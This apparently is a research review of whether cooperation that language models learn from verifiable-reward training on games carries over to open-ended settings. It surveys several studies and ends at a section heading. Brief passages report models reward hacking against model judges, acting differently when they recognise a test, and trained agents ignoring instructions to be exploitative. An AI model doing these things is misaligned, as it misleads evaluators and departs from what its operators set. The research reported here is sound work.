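# Whether cooperation learned from verifiable rewards carries over to open-ended settings

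## What is being trained, and what would count as transfer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training language models. The model attempts a task many times, a fixed rule or program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers first applied it on a large scale to mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with the correct one or run the code to see whether it works. Researchers have since extended it to tasks that involve other agents, such as negotiating a price or playing hidden-role games like Werewolf, in which some players hide which side they are on and the rules determine who wins.

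Much of the cooperation people want from AI systems happens in open-ended settings, where no such rule exists. When a model helps two colleagues settle a disagreement, or arranges a delivery with another company's agent, no program can compute afterwards whether it behaved well. If training in scored games made models more honest or considerate in these settings, developers would have a cheap way to teach cooperation. The growing use of RLVR would be concerning, however, if this training taught models only how to score or weakened good habits they already had. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from small open models.

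### How a score changes a model

Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts a request for the sum of all prime numbers below 20 with a request for an explanation of opportunity cost. For the first, a program can extract the final number from the response, compare it with 77, and return a reward of 1 or 0. For the second, someone or something has to judge clarity, completeness and helpfulness. Lambert was among the researchers who coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). They considered calling the rewards "ground truth" but chose "verifiable" because a program can often verify a result that has no single right answer. Unit tests, for example, accept any code that works. The same is true of games, since many different conversations can win the same round of Werewolf.

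Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is one widely used way of turning scores into changes in the model. It begins with a group of independent attempts at the same prompt. For the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek generated 16 attempts per question. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, had their model play each starting arrangement of a game eight times. Each attempt gets a reward, and the algorithm then computes how good the attempt was by the standard of its own group:

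advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a model plays a game eight times and wins twice, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The mean reward is 0.25. Two attempts lie 0.75 above it and six lie 0.25 below it, so the variance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) ÷ 8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.433. Each win gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each loss gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. This follows the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the group size. Dividing by seven instead of eight gives advantages slightly closer to zero. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the two winning attempts and lowers it for the tokens in the six losing ones.

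An attempt's advantage depends only on how it scored relative to the others, so scoring wins as +1 and losses as −1 produces exactly the same advantages. A rare success has a large effect on training, since a single win in eight attempts would get an advantage of +2.65. If all eight attempts win or all eight lose, every advantage is zero and there is no training signal. *RePO* (2025) identifies this weakness in tasks that are too easy or too hard.

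One number covers a whole attempt, and this is the most important detail for social behaviour. In the work by He and colleagues, the advantage for a game applies to every turn the model took in it. Training therefore makes everything the model said in a lost game less likely, including honest and useful remarks, and makes a lie in a won game more likely. Over thousands of games this noise averages out, and training reinforces whatever tended to go with winning, which includes cooperation only if the rules of the game reward it.

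GRPO also discourages large changes to the model in two ways. It limits how much a single update can gain by making a token more or less probable, and it penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. The penalty's weight is 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, 0.02 in the social games of He and colleagues, and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, where DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. These weights come from different setups, so they are not strictly comparable. The penalty is one of the few things in the procedure that protect unscored habits.

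In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the model imitates example texts, and nothing scores the outcome. *DeepSeekMath* puts supervised fine-tuning and GRPO into one formula, in which every imitated example has a weight of 1, while GRPO's weights depend on the reward and can be negative. Imitation therefore never pushes a model directly away from its own failures. Lambert writes that fine-tuning on instructions usually passes over its data once or twice, whereas RLVR may return to the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times. With that much repetition, a model could easily learn the quirks of those problems, although Lambert also reports that the improvements extend to some domains the model has never seen.

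Experiments often combine the two. He and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on turns that stronger models had played in games they won, then applied GRPO. A before-and-after comparison has to separate the effects of these stages, because a model can pick up habits from imitation rather than from the reward.

### Games in which cooperation has a price

To test for cooperation, researchers need situations where cooperating costs something. The standard ones are social dilemmas: games in which each player gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, and *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) gives it to language models with these points, the first number in each cell going to player A:

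| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A gets more by defecting in either case, and so does B, so two players who each look after themselves get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Only the order of the payoffs matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), any game has this form if defecting alone gives a player more than mutual cooperation, which gives more than mutual defection, which gives more than cooperating alone.

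Suppose GRPO trains a model on this game with a partner who always cooperates, and in eight attempts the model cooperates four times and defects four times. If the reward is the model's own points, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 5. The mean is 4, so the advantages are −1 for cooperating and +1 for defecting, and training pushes the model towards defection. If the reward is the two players' total, cooperating earns 6 and defecting earns 5, and the signs reverse. Both rewards are equally verifiable, so "training on a social dilemma" can mean training a model either to cooperate or to defect. The choice of reward is therefore the first thing to look for in any experiment. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, for example, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) wrote moral principles directly into the reward.

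When the game is repeated, even a selfish player can have reason to cooperate. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds, constant defection earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points and constant cooperation earns 30. A purely selfish player would cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, earning 32. We can therefore learn very little about a player's motives from nine rounds of cooperation, and more from its move in the tenth.

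The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) reports a version played by human subjects, in which four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common project. Every token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, for a total of 1.6. Each player earns 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything and 20 if nobody contributes. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, the free-rider earns 44 and the others earn 24. Because contributors get back only 0.4 tokens for each one they give, contributing nothing is the selfish choice whatever the others do.

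Fehr and Gächter ran the game with fixed groups and with groups that changed at random every round, so that players had almost no chance of meeting the same people again and no future favours to earn. Without a way to punish free-riders, between 53 and 75 percent of subjects contributed nothing in the final round. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had language models play a close variant of this game, with the same 20 tokens and multiplier but seven players and an option to join a group that could reward and punish its members.

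### Willingness and ability

A cooperative disposition is a tendency to choose mutual benefit when exploiting others would pay more. Cooperative skill is the ability to coordinate with, inform and understand others, whatever that ability is used for. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this field, also distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do in its call for proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, and adds that a cooperative agent need not be a pushover. An agent that always cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma is easy to exploit, and few people would want it acting for them.

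Cooperative skill and cooperative disposition can exist without each other. A confidence trickster, for example, can understand his victims very well without being disposed to cooperate with them. Skill helps most clearly where interests coincide, as in the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters both do best by going after the stag together but each fears being left alone with it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that a simple announcement can solve this problem, because a hunter who expects the other to go after the stag does best by joining in. An announcement doesn't solve a single-round prisoner's dilemma, because the speaker would still gain by breaking it. Better results in the Stag Hunt can therefore come from skill alone. Cooperation in a single-round prisoner's dilemma is better evidence of disposition, provided that the player understands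 the payoffs.

Dafoe and colleagues list understanding, communication, commitment and institutions among the capabilities that cooperation needs, and warn that some of these are close to the capabilities needed for coercion. The Cooperative AI Foundation similarly points out that understanding other agents also helps in deceiving and manipulating them.

Communication involves both skill and disposition, since an agent needs skill to make a partner understand a message and a disposition to keep the message true when a false one would bring an advantage. Norm-following divides in the same way. Cecilia Elena Tilli's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes the competence to recognise a group's norms from the tendency to comply with them. Among agents that comply, it separates out those that do so only to avoid the consequences of breaking a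 norm. Scored games make it hard to tell these agents from the others. For instance, the training used by He and colleagues penalises moves that the game program cannot read, so a model that learns to make legal moves has learned what the program accepts, which is quite different from keeping to a norm that nobody enforces.

### Five distances from the training task

Transfer is a change in a model's behaviour on tasks it was not trained on, caused by training on other tasks. To show it, researchers need to give the model the same held-out tests before and after training. He and colleagues compare the untrained model, the fine-tuned model and the model after RLVR on 720 fixed starting arrangements. How impressive a positive result is depends on how far the test is from the training, and it helps to separate five distances.

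The smallest step in transfer is to a new partner in the same game. A model that always trains against one opponent can learn that opponent's habits and little else, so He and colleagues trained against one model and tested against another. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) defines cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve mutual gains across many environments and with many different co-players.

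The next case keeps the same game but changes the story around it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who each own a cap and would prefer the other's. Each can hand over their cap or keep it, and the payoffs have the form of the prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents the same dilemma through a defence minister who must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same decision. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* keeps the points from the table above and renames the two moves "cooperate fairly" and "exploit".

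Wording of this kind can have large effects before any training. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that, with the payoffs fixed, a story about sharing among friends raised cooperation by about 31 percentage points over a business story. The exact size is uncertain because the estimate covers three models and four games and uses rates reconstructed from earlier publications. Still, an effect near that size could easily be mistaken for a training effect if the experimenters changed the story and did not test an untrained model with the new one.

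Cooperating in a new game with a similar structure would be a more distant form of transfer. *Same Game, Different Story* includes a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone cooperator gets 2 points and mutual defection gives each player 3. Swapping those two numbers turns the game into Snowdrift, also known as Chicken, where the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. A model that has learned to give weight to the other player's points may cooperate in both games, but so may a model that has only learned to pick the option called C. *MoralReason* (2025) raises this objection to the work of Tennant and colleagues, who trained on a repeated prisoner's dilemma and tested on other small games. It argues that generalization is difficult to prove when the training and test games are so alike. This sort of test therefore cannot settle whether the model learned something general.

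In a game with a different structure, the trained move may be unavailable or unwise. The number of players can change, or the game may involve long conversations and hidden information. Sharing everything one knows helps a team find a hidden opponent, but a seller who reveals the lowest acceptable price will lose money. Anything that transfers to such different games has to be more general than a particular move. *Pedagogical Games* tests for this by training a model only on numerical games, without any moral language. It then measures transfer by an outcome that can still be counted, the number of harmful actions the model takes in interactive environments whose content is unrelated to the games.

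Conversation with no score is the setting furthest from the training tasks, and transfer to it is the hardest to measure, partly because there are no known payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, an experimenter knows that a model that cooperates with a cooperating partner gave up the 2 extra points it would have earned by defecting. When a model is frank and considerate in an ordinary conversation, nobody knows whether it gave up anything, so we can't tell from the conversation whether it is disposed to cooperate when tempted not to.

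Someone or something also has to judge whether the model behaved well. Where no rule can do this, researchers usually use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's output. Such judges are expensive, noisy and open to reward hacking, according to He and colleagues. Reward hacking means that a model finds outputs that score well without being good. The second reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* used preference-based rewards from learned models only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. Often the human in the conversation is also played by a language model, called a user simulator, and the results then depend partly on how well it imitates people.

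Tilli argues that complex scenarios also make it hard to separate a model's willingness to cooperate from its general reasoning ability, and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The second problem may be less serious in some settings. Cobben and colleagues searched the written reasoning of ten models for signs that they had recognised a test and adjusted to it, and found an average rate of 0.34 percent, though this method would miss cases where a model did not write down that it had done so.

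Keeping a single checkable feature in an otherwise free conversation partly avoids these problems. He and colleagues, for example, use dialogues in which an assistant has an incentive to conceal unfavourable information, since a false statement about a known fact is easier to identify than a lack of consideration. This measures honesty under one kind of pressure, but not the other parts of cooperation.

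Training could have one of three effects at these distances, and the effect may differ between skill and disposition. The behaviour could carry over, so that a model that has learned to cooperate in tasks scored by a program also cooperates more in unscored ones. The model could instead learn only how to score in its training games and behave elsewhere much as it did before. Or rewarding the model for wins or correct answers could make it less cooperative in situations that the reward never covered.

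## The case that cooperation learned in games carries over

The argument for transfer is that a rule-based reward can express a principle that applies beyond one particular game. Developers have to write the value they want as a formula, which others can read and dispute, whereas a model trained on human preferences absorbs values from people's choices between pairs of outputs without anyone writing those values down. A principle such as "Do not exploit someone who has just cooperated with you" makes as much sense in a shared kitchen as in a prisoner's dilemma. If training makes a model act on that principle, rather than on a habit of choosing a certain move, the training should change its behavior wherever the principle applies.

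Training may not have to teach the principle from scratch, because a language model has already processed many texts about promises, fairness and betrayal. Rewards in a game might only need to make the model more likely to act on concepts it already has. Fine-tuning on narrow tasks has changed models' behaviour in other domains, according to work by Betley and colleagues cited in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026). That paper also suggests, from its own experiments, that developers' training choices already create cooperative dispositions that nobody designed. If so, developers could plausibly change how cooperative a model is deliberately.

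Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, who favour written rewards, suggested in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment* (2023) that values learned only from human data might generalize better, though with a greater risk of reward hacking. The following year they tried written rewards on a language model.

### Two moral rewards for one game

Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma2-2b-it, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO that compares each result with a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of a group average. They based their two moral rewards on different schools of ethics. Deontological ethics judges an action by whether it breaks a duty, so the deontological reward is a fixed penalty for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round.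 Utilitarianism judges an action by the total good it produces, so the utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points.

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs given earlier, a single move would earn these rewards:

| Reward | Partner | Model cooperates | Model defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | cooperates | 3 | 5 |
| Own points | defects | 0 | 1 |
| Utilitarian | cooperates | 6 | 5 |
| Utilitarian | defects | 5 | 2 |
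| Deontological | cooperated last round | 0 | penalty |
| Deontological | defected last round | 0 | 0 |

The two moral rewards favour different behaviour. Under the utilitarian reward, cooperating is better whatever the partner does, by 3 points against a defector and 1 point against a cooperator. A model that learns this perfectly will be very easy to exploit. Under the deontological reward, both moves earn zero after the partner defects. Tit-for-tat players and players who always cooperate both avoid the penalty, so training on this reward could produce either one.

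Tennant and colleagues also used moral rewards to train a model out of a selfish strategy it had already learned. This matters because developers rarely start with a model that has no habits. They then tested their models on four other two-player, two-move games and reported that some of the moral strategies carried over to several of those games.

However, the utilitarian model cooperated whatever the payoffs were, which suggests that it learned to pick a particular move rather than to maximize the players' total payoff. Cooperating does maximize the total in the Stag Hunt, but in Defective Coordination, another of the test games, both players earn the most when both defect. A model that had learned to maximize the total would defect there.

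The test prompts differed from the training prompts only in the payoffs and the labels of the two actions, so an even simpler explanation is that the model just chose whichever action came first in the list, a possibility Tennant and colleagues concede. *MoralReason* objects to the similarity of the prompts and to the large number of training steps, which gave the model plenty of opportunity to memorize the format. The experiment shows that a written moral reward can change how a small model plays the game it trains on, but it is weak evidence of transfer. A test with the order of the actions reversed would have made the result much easier to interpret.

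### From moves to written dilemmas

In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) trained larger models with this kind of reward and tested them on stories. The models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a tit-for-tat partner for up to 200 episodes. Their reward was the game's payoff plus a moral judgement of their moves, with a weight of one half. A control group trained on the payoff alone.

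The test consisted of 30 short scenarios with four possible actions each. In one of them, a poor family needs medicine for a sick child and cannot pay, while a wealthy customer waits impatiently. A single research group had rated every action for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and fairness on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the average scores, where lower is better:

| Model | Before training | Game payoff only | With moral reward |
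|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.035 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.050 | 0.083 | 0.072 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.086 | 0.069 | 0.065 |

All three models scored slightly better with the moral reward than with the game payoff alone, but the 9B model still scored worse than it had before any training. These differences are all small. Singh reports confidence intervals of at least ±0.037 for changes on the same 30 scenarios when a hostile prompt pushes the model to misbehave, so none of the gains in the table is distinguishable from chance.

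The largest model clearly did worse on a second test after training with the moral reward. Singh asked each model 200 yes-or-no questions from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgements, half about commonsense morality and half about duties. The 27B model's accuracy fell from 78.0 to 66.5 percent with the moral reward, but was almost unchanged, at 77.5 percent, after training on the payoff alone. Singh found that the model's answers remained readable and that its judgements had changed. A second copy of the 27B model, trained with a moral judgement of its written reasoning instead of its moves, also fell to 66.5 percent. The two smaller models did not lose accuracy in this way, but the largest model's result is hardly what we would expect if it had learned a moral principle from the game.

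*MoralReason* trains on written dilemmas instead of games, with a reward that a program can still compute. An and Du took 680 dilemmas with two options each and had Claude Sonnet 4 decide which option a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist would choose. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, for each framework. Each copy earned 3 points for choosing the option that matched its framework, lost 1 point for choosing the other and lost 3 for an unclear answer. It could also earn up to 2 points by using words typical of the framework. They trained with GRPO on 119 dilemmas on which the frameworks disagreed, and tested on 50 more from the same dataset.

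An and Du scored how far the model's choices leaned towards utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, with the three scores adding up to 1. The utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964. The deontological score rose from 0.207 to 0.657 halfway through training and then declined. Training on virtue ethics did not raise its score above the initial 0.586. They used the test dilemmas to choose the best score during training, which inflates the deontological result in particular.

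The order of the options may explain part of the utilitarian gain. In An and Du's reported distribution, the second option is the utilitarian choice in about 41 percent of dilemmas and the deontological choice in about 25 percent. This gap can only come from the roughly one quarter of dilemmas on which the frameworks disagree, so the second option is probably the utilitarian choice in most of those. Unless the prompts varied the order, a model could score well just by learning to favor option B, a problem very similar to the one with the matrix games.

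At most, this is transfer from some written dilemmas to similar ones. It supports one step of the argument by showing that a reward computed by fixed rules can shift moral choices in text. It does not show whether training on a game with no moral text would have the same effect.

### Numbers in training, fewer harmful actions in the test

*Pedagogical Games* (ICML 2026) provides the best evidence that cooperation learned in games can carry over. After training on purely numerical games with explicitly defined moral rewards, the model took up to 35 percent fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. The training and test settings differ far more than those in the work of Tennant and colleagues. A habit of choosing the first action in a list would reduce harm only if the environments happened to list the harmful actions later.

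The figure of "up to 35 percent" is the best case, not the average. The number of harmful actions can also fall because a model does less of everything or has become worse at carrying out plans. To tell whether a model is more considerate or just more passive, we need to know how well it still completed its tasks. Avoiding harm is also only one part of cooperation, so a model that harms no one can still cooperate poorly.

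The effect appeared only after training on repeated public goods games, not pairwise reciprocity games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. We could learn a lot about what transfers from this difference, which has several possible explanations.

One is that pairwise games and public goods games reward different rules of behaviour. In a pairwise game, a model can do well by reacting to its partner's last move, but that rule is useless where there is no move to react to. In a public goods game, each decision affects a whole group. In the version described earlier, each contributed token pays 0.4 tokens to each of four players, so a player who keeps a token has 0.6 tokens more than if she had contributed it, and the other three lose 1.2 between them. A reward based on the group's total would teach the model to avoid small private gains that cause larger losses for others, as many harmful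 actions outside games do.

Self-interest may also play a part. Over ten rounds against a tit-for-tat partner, a selfish player cooperates nine times, so a moral reward and a selfish one favor almost the same moves. A model trained this way could learn that cooperating benefits it, which gives it no reason to hold back when harming someone would benefit it more. In a public goods game, a player who stops contributing to punish a free-rider also hurts everyone who did contribute. This makes cooperation harder to enforce, so a moral reward has to move the model further from selfish play.

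The number of players could itself matter. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses groups of three because three is the smallest number that allows coalition-like behaviour and other effects that can't arise between two players. It prompts the models to reason about the whole group's history. Training on such prompts may prepare models better for environments with several characters.

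These explanations would be fairly easy to separate. A two-player public goods game keeps the tokens and the contributions but removes the group. If training on it still reduced harmful actions, group size could not be the reason. A prisoner's dilemma played only once with each partner would remove the selfish reason to cooperate while keeping the number of players at two.

*Pedagogical Games* also found transfer only when the game's complexity matched the model's capability. This is consistent with GRPO, which lacks a training signal when tasks are too easy or too hard. If a game is too complex for the model, it may also learn only a crude habit, because it cannot work out how its moves affect the other players.

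The need to match the game to the model makes other results harder to interpret. The two-billion-parameter model of Tennant and colleagues may have learned a fixed move because of its size, in which case a failure to transfer would be weak evidence about larger models. But researchers who try many combinations of games and models will probably find one that works by luck. The finding would be much more convincing if someone predicted a good match and then confirmed it.

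### One cooperative agent in a team of five

*You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effects in this area. It used supervised fine-tuning on cooperative text filtered for quality, so it can show that cooperation transfers, but not that it transfers from verifiable rewards.

The Red-Black Game is a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, team members speak in turn and then decide by majority vote whether to cooperate. Both teams gain 3 points if both cooperate and lose 3 if both defect, while a team that defects alone gains 6 at the other team's expense. Three rounds count for more, the last of them tenfold, which makes defecting increasingly tempting.

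Hsing and colleagues had a larger model, Kimi-K2, play 10,000 games under instructions to argue for cooperation. They kept examples in which the model chose to cooperate and justified this by the common good, whatever the other side did, and discarded reasoning based on retaliation or purely on outcomes. They then trained Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, to imitate the remaining text. RLVR with a team's own points as the reward would instead have favoured whichever arguments led to more points, and against any fixed opponent a team scores more by defecting.

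The trained agent, which Hsing and colleagues call a seed, joined four unmodified copies of Qwen3-14B in stories it had not seen in training. The team's cooperation rate rose from 24.8 to 62.2 percent. The seed had only one of the five votes, so it must have changed how the others voted. A team of only trained agents cooperated in 95.6 percent of rounds. As a control, Hsing and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on about 10,600 examples of general reasoning, and a full team of these agents cooperated in only 31 percent of rounds. The change therefore came from the content of the training text, not from fine-tuning itself.

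To test how one agent could influence the rest, it was allowed to announce its choice and vote but not to give reasons. Cooperation fell from 62 to 38 percent, so about two thirds of the gain over the unmodified team depended on the agent's arguments. Much of what the agent had learned was therefore skill at persuasion.

Other figures from the muted test are harder to explain. With three or four trained agents, who hold a majority of the votes, the cooperation rate was only 50 percent. Perhaps the agents themselves voted for cooperation less often when they couldn't argue for it. Or the rate may be an average over both teams, with the opposing team still defecting. The two teams' combined score in these games was zero, which is what one cooperating team and one defecting team would produce.

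Persuasion can spread defection as well as cooperation. When Hsing and colleagues trained an agent on arguments for defection instead of cooperation and placed it among copies of Llama-3.1-8B, cooperation fell from 62 to 13 percent. Even if a few well-trained agents can improve the behaviour of many, one badly trained agent could do as much damage.

The test least like the training was Sugarscape, a simulated world in which 100 agents move around a grid and need both sugar and spice to survive. Each agent uses up one of the two much faster than the other, so agents have to trade. They negotiate in pairs, and either side can break its promise after agreeing to a trade. All agents were prompted to be exploitative. The share of encounters that ended in a completed trade was 21.6 percent in a population of unmodified agents and 91.5 percent in a population trained on the Red-Black Game. Because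 every agent in the second population was trained, the result does not show that a single trained agent can change a population.

When trained agents shared Sugarscape with ordinary ones, they had much less influence than in the team game, where every member hears every argument. An agent in Sugarscape can only affect those it meets. Ordinary agents completed 34.8 percent of trades among themselves when no trained agents were present, 30.2 percent when trained agents made up 40 percent of the population, and 38.2 percent when trained agents made up half.

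The jump to 91.5 percent is impressive because the model had never seen Sugarscape in training. But it doesn't clearly show a cooperative disposition, since trading honestly was also the best way to survive. In the trained population, 85 percent of agents survived to old age, compared with 13 percent in the untrained one, and they had about three times as much wealth when they died. The untrained agents may have failed because they followed a self-destructive prompt. The trained agents either better understood the value of trade or were less inclined to follow the instruction to exploit others. A company might object if its purchasing agent ignored instructions in this way, even if the result was better for everyone.

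The effect was smaller in a public goods game, where contributions from the unmodified players rose from 58.5 with no trained agents to 73.4 with four. This result is more informative because the players chose an amount instead of one of two moves, so the trained agents' influence didn't depend on the original game's format.

Developers can also start from a written value when they fine-tune a model on text. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025) defined a utility function, a formula for how much an agent values each outcome, with a parameter for moral concern. They set this parameter to 0 for a selfish agent and 0.5 for a moral one, generated example answers from the formula, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on them. A fairly small set of examples substantially changed the model's behaviour in games, although both agents sometimes acted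 against their own stated beliefs. Writing a formula therefore has the advantage of stating a value openly, whether developers use it to compute rewards or to produce examples. The case for RLVR in particular needs evidence that learning from rewards transfers at least as well as fine-tuning on examples. Hsing and colleagues leave open whether agents trained with reinforcement learning would spread cooperation better than theirs.

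### When the wrong lesson carries over

Experience in one game can also make models less cooperative in another. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) designed a curriculum of increasingly difficult games meant to teach cooperation. Groups of four models played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, then one with four players, then a short public goods game, and finally a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish each other. Models that had gone through the whole curriculum earned an average of 153.6 tokens in the final game, 27.4 percent less than the 211.7 earned by models that had played nothing beforehand.

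Madmoun and Lahlou taught the models through prompts, without training any weights. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 read the record of the games and wrote a short strategic lesson, which the researchers added to the prompts for the next stage. To test whether the games or the lessons had done the harm, they kept the same games but replaced the lessons with neutral advice, such as to consider the options carefully. Average payoffs rose to 251.1 tokens, well above those of the models that had played no earlier games.

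The lessons were correct for the games they came from. The two prisoner's dilemmas lasted only three rounds, and a selfish player has little to gain from cooperating in so short a game. The models then applied the same lessons to a ten-round game with punishment, where cooperation had a better chance. One model's output included an argument for defecting from the first round because mutual defection was inevitable. Madmoun and Lahlou call this "learned pessimism" and found it in 62 percent of the reasoning they examined under the full curriculum, compared with less than 5 percent under neutral lessons.

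Payoffs are an imperfect measure of cooperation in this game, because punishment also uses up tokens. In a separate experiment with the same rules, letting players send a one-word message raised contributions from 48 to 71 percent but lowered the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. But the groups that had gone through a curriculum also moved towards defection faster than the others, so more punishment does not fully explain their lower payoffs.

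Since the lessons were text in a prompt, they may not have the same effect as rewards that change a model's weights. A model can quote a lesson and apply it too literally, whereas RLVR gives it no explicit lesson to quote. But RLVR poses a similar danger, because if a model trains mostly on games where defecting is the better choice, the expectation that others will defect may carry over just as well as a cooperative principle would. Madmoun and Lahlou suggest starting instead with coordination games, such as the Stag Hunt, where trusting the other players is rewarded, and testing whether fine-tuning makes cooperation more robust than lessons in a prompt do.

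## The case that models learn the task and not the disposition

A reward computed from the outcome is the same however the model reached that outcome, so it doesn't favour a general lesson over a habit such as picking the first option in a list. The habit is often easier to learn. On this view, RLVR teaches a model whatever regularity in the tasks predicts the score, and the resulting behaviour doesn't carry over to settings that lack that regularity.

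Most of the evidence for this view concerns skills, which are easier to test than dispositions because the questions that test them have right answers. The most closely studied skill is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend.

### Tracking what other people believe

In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Someone who tracks Sally's beliefs will expect her to look in the basket. Harder questions nest one belief inside another. "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" is a second-order question, and some datasets go up to the fourth order. Tracking beliefs looks well suited to RLVR because a program can check every answer.

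Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, on three datasets. Hi-ToM consists of template stories in which people move objects between containers. FANToM consists of conversations that people join and leave, so that some of them miss what the others heard. ExploreToM contains stories that a search program built to be difficult for language models. The three datasets can be combined in seven ways, and Sarangi and Salam trained one model on each combination, with 900 examples per dataset. A correct answer earned 1 point and a correct format 0.1. They then tested every model on all three datasets and on OpenToM, a collection of longer stories that they had kept out of training. These are the percentages of correct answers:

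| Training data | Hi-ToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM (held-out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 27.0 | 57.5 | 59.2 |
| Hi-ToM | 82.9 | 18.5 | 56.9 | 59.9 |
| FANToM | 41.7 | 91.5 | 54.4 | 59.9 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | 85.1 | 60.0 |
| Hi-ToM, FANToM | 71.7 | 93.0 | 59.5 | 61.8 |
| Hi-ToM, ExploreToM | 81.2 | 24.0 | 83.2 | 61.2 |
| FANToM, ExploreToM | 42.5 | 91.0 | 79.0 | 56.9 |
| All three | 81.2 | 92.0 | 81.1 | 59.4 |

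Every model improved greatly on the datasets it had trained on, but none clearly improved on OpenToM. With about 600 OpenToM questions, chance could move a score by roughly 4 points in either direction, which is enough to explain the whole range of scores from 56.9 to 61.8. There could also be a real gain too small for this test to detect.

The untrained model in the table had a prompt asking it to reason step by step. Without that prompt, it scored 55.3 percent on OpenToM, and using that score as the baseline would have shown a gain for all seven mixtures. The prompted score is the fairer baseline because the trained models had also learned to reason before answering.

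The fall on FANToM from 27 to 14.5 percent after training on ExploreToM is not clear evidence that the skill was damaged. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing should get about half right. The untrained model was probably choosing the wrong answer systematically, and training on ExploreToM strengthened that tendency. This also makes the rise to over 90 percent less impressive, since reversing all of the untrained model's answers would score 73 percent.

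The gain disappeared when the question changed. Sarangi and Salam asked the models to list the characters in a FANToM conversation who knew a certain fact. A model that could track who had heard what should do well on this, but the model trained on FANToM alone got 40.9 percent right, slightly less than the untrained model's 43.0 percent.

The Hi-ToM results are the most suspicious. The untrained model did worse on more deeply nested beliefs, as people do, scoring 65.8 percent on first-order questions and 34.2 percent on fourth-order ones. After training on the first three orders, it scored 73.3 percent on the first order, 77.5 on the second, 86.7 on the third and 94.2 on the fourth, which it had not been trained on. Training on fourth-order questions alone lowered its first-order score to 35.0 percent. It is hard to see how someone could understand what Anna thinks Ben thinks Carl thinks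 Dora believes without understanding what Anna believes.

The version that Sarangi and Salam published a year later, *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* (2026), reaches much the same conclusion. The earlier paper reported that held-out accuracy stayed flat throughout training, while the later one reports some held-out improvements. These occur at unpredictable points in training and do not extend to other held-out benchmarks. A researcher who saved the model at one of those points and tested it on only one benchmark could easily report transfer.

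### Shortcuts in the data

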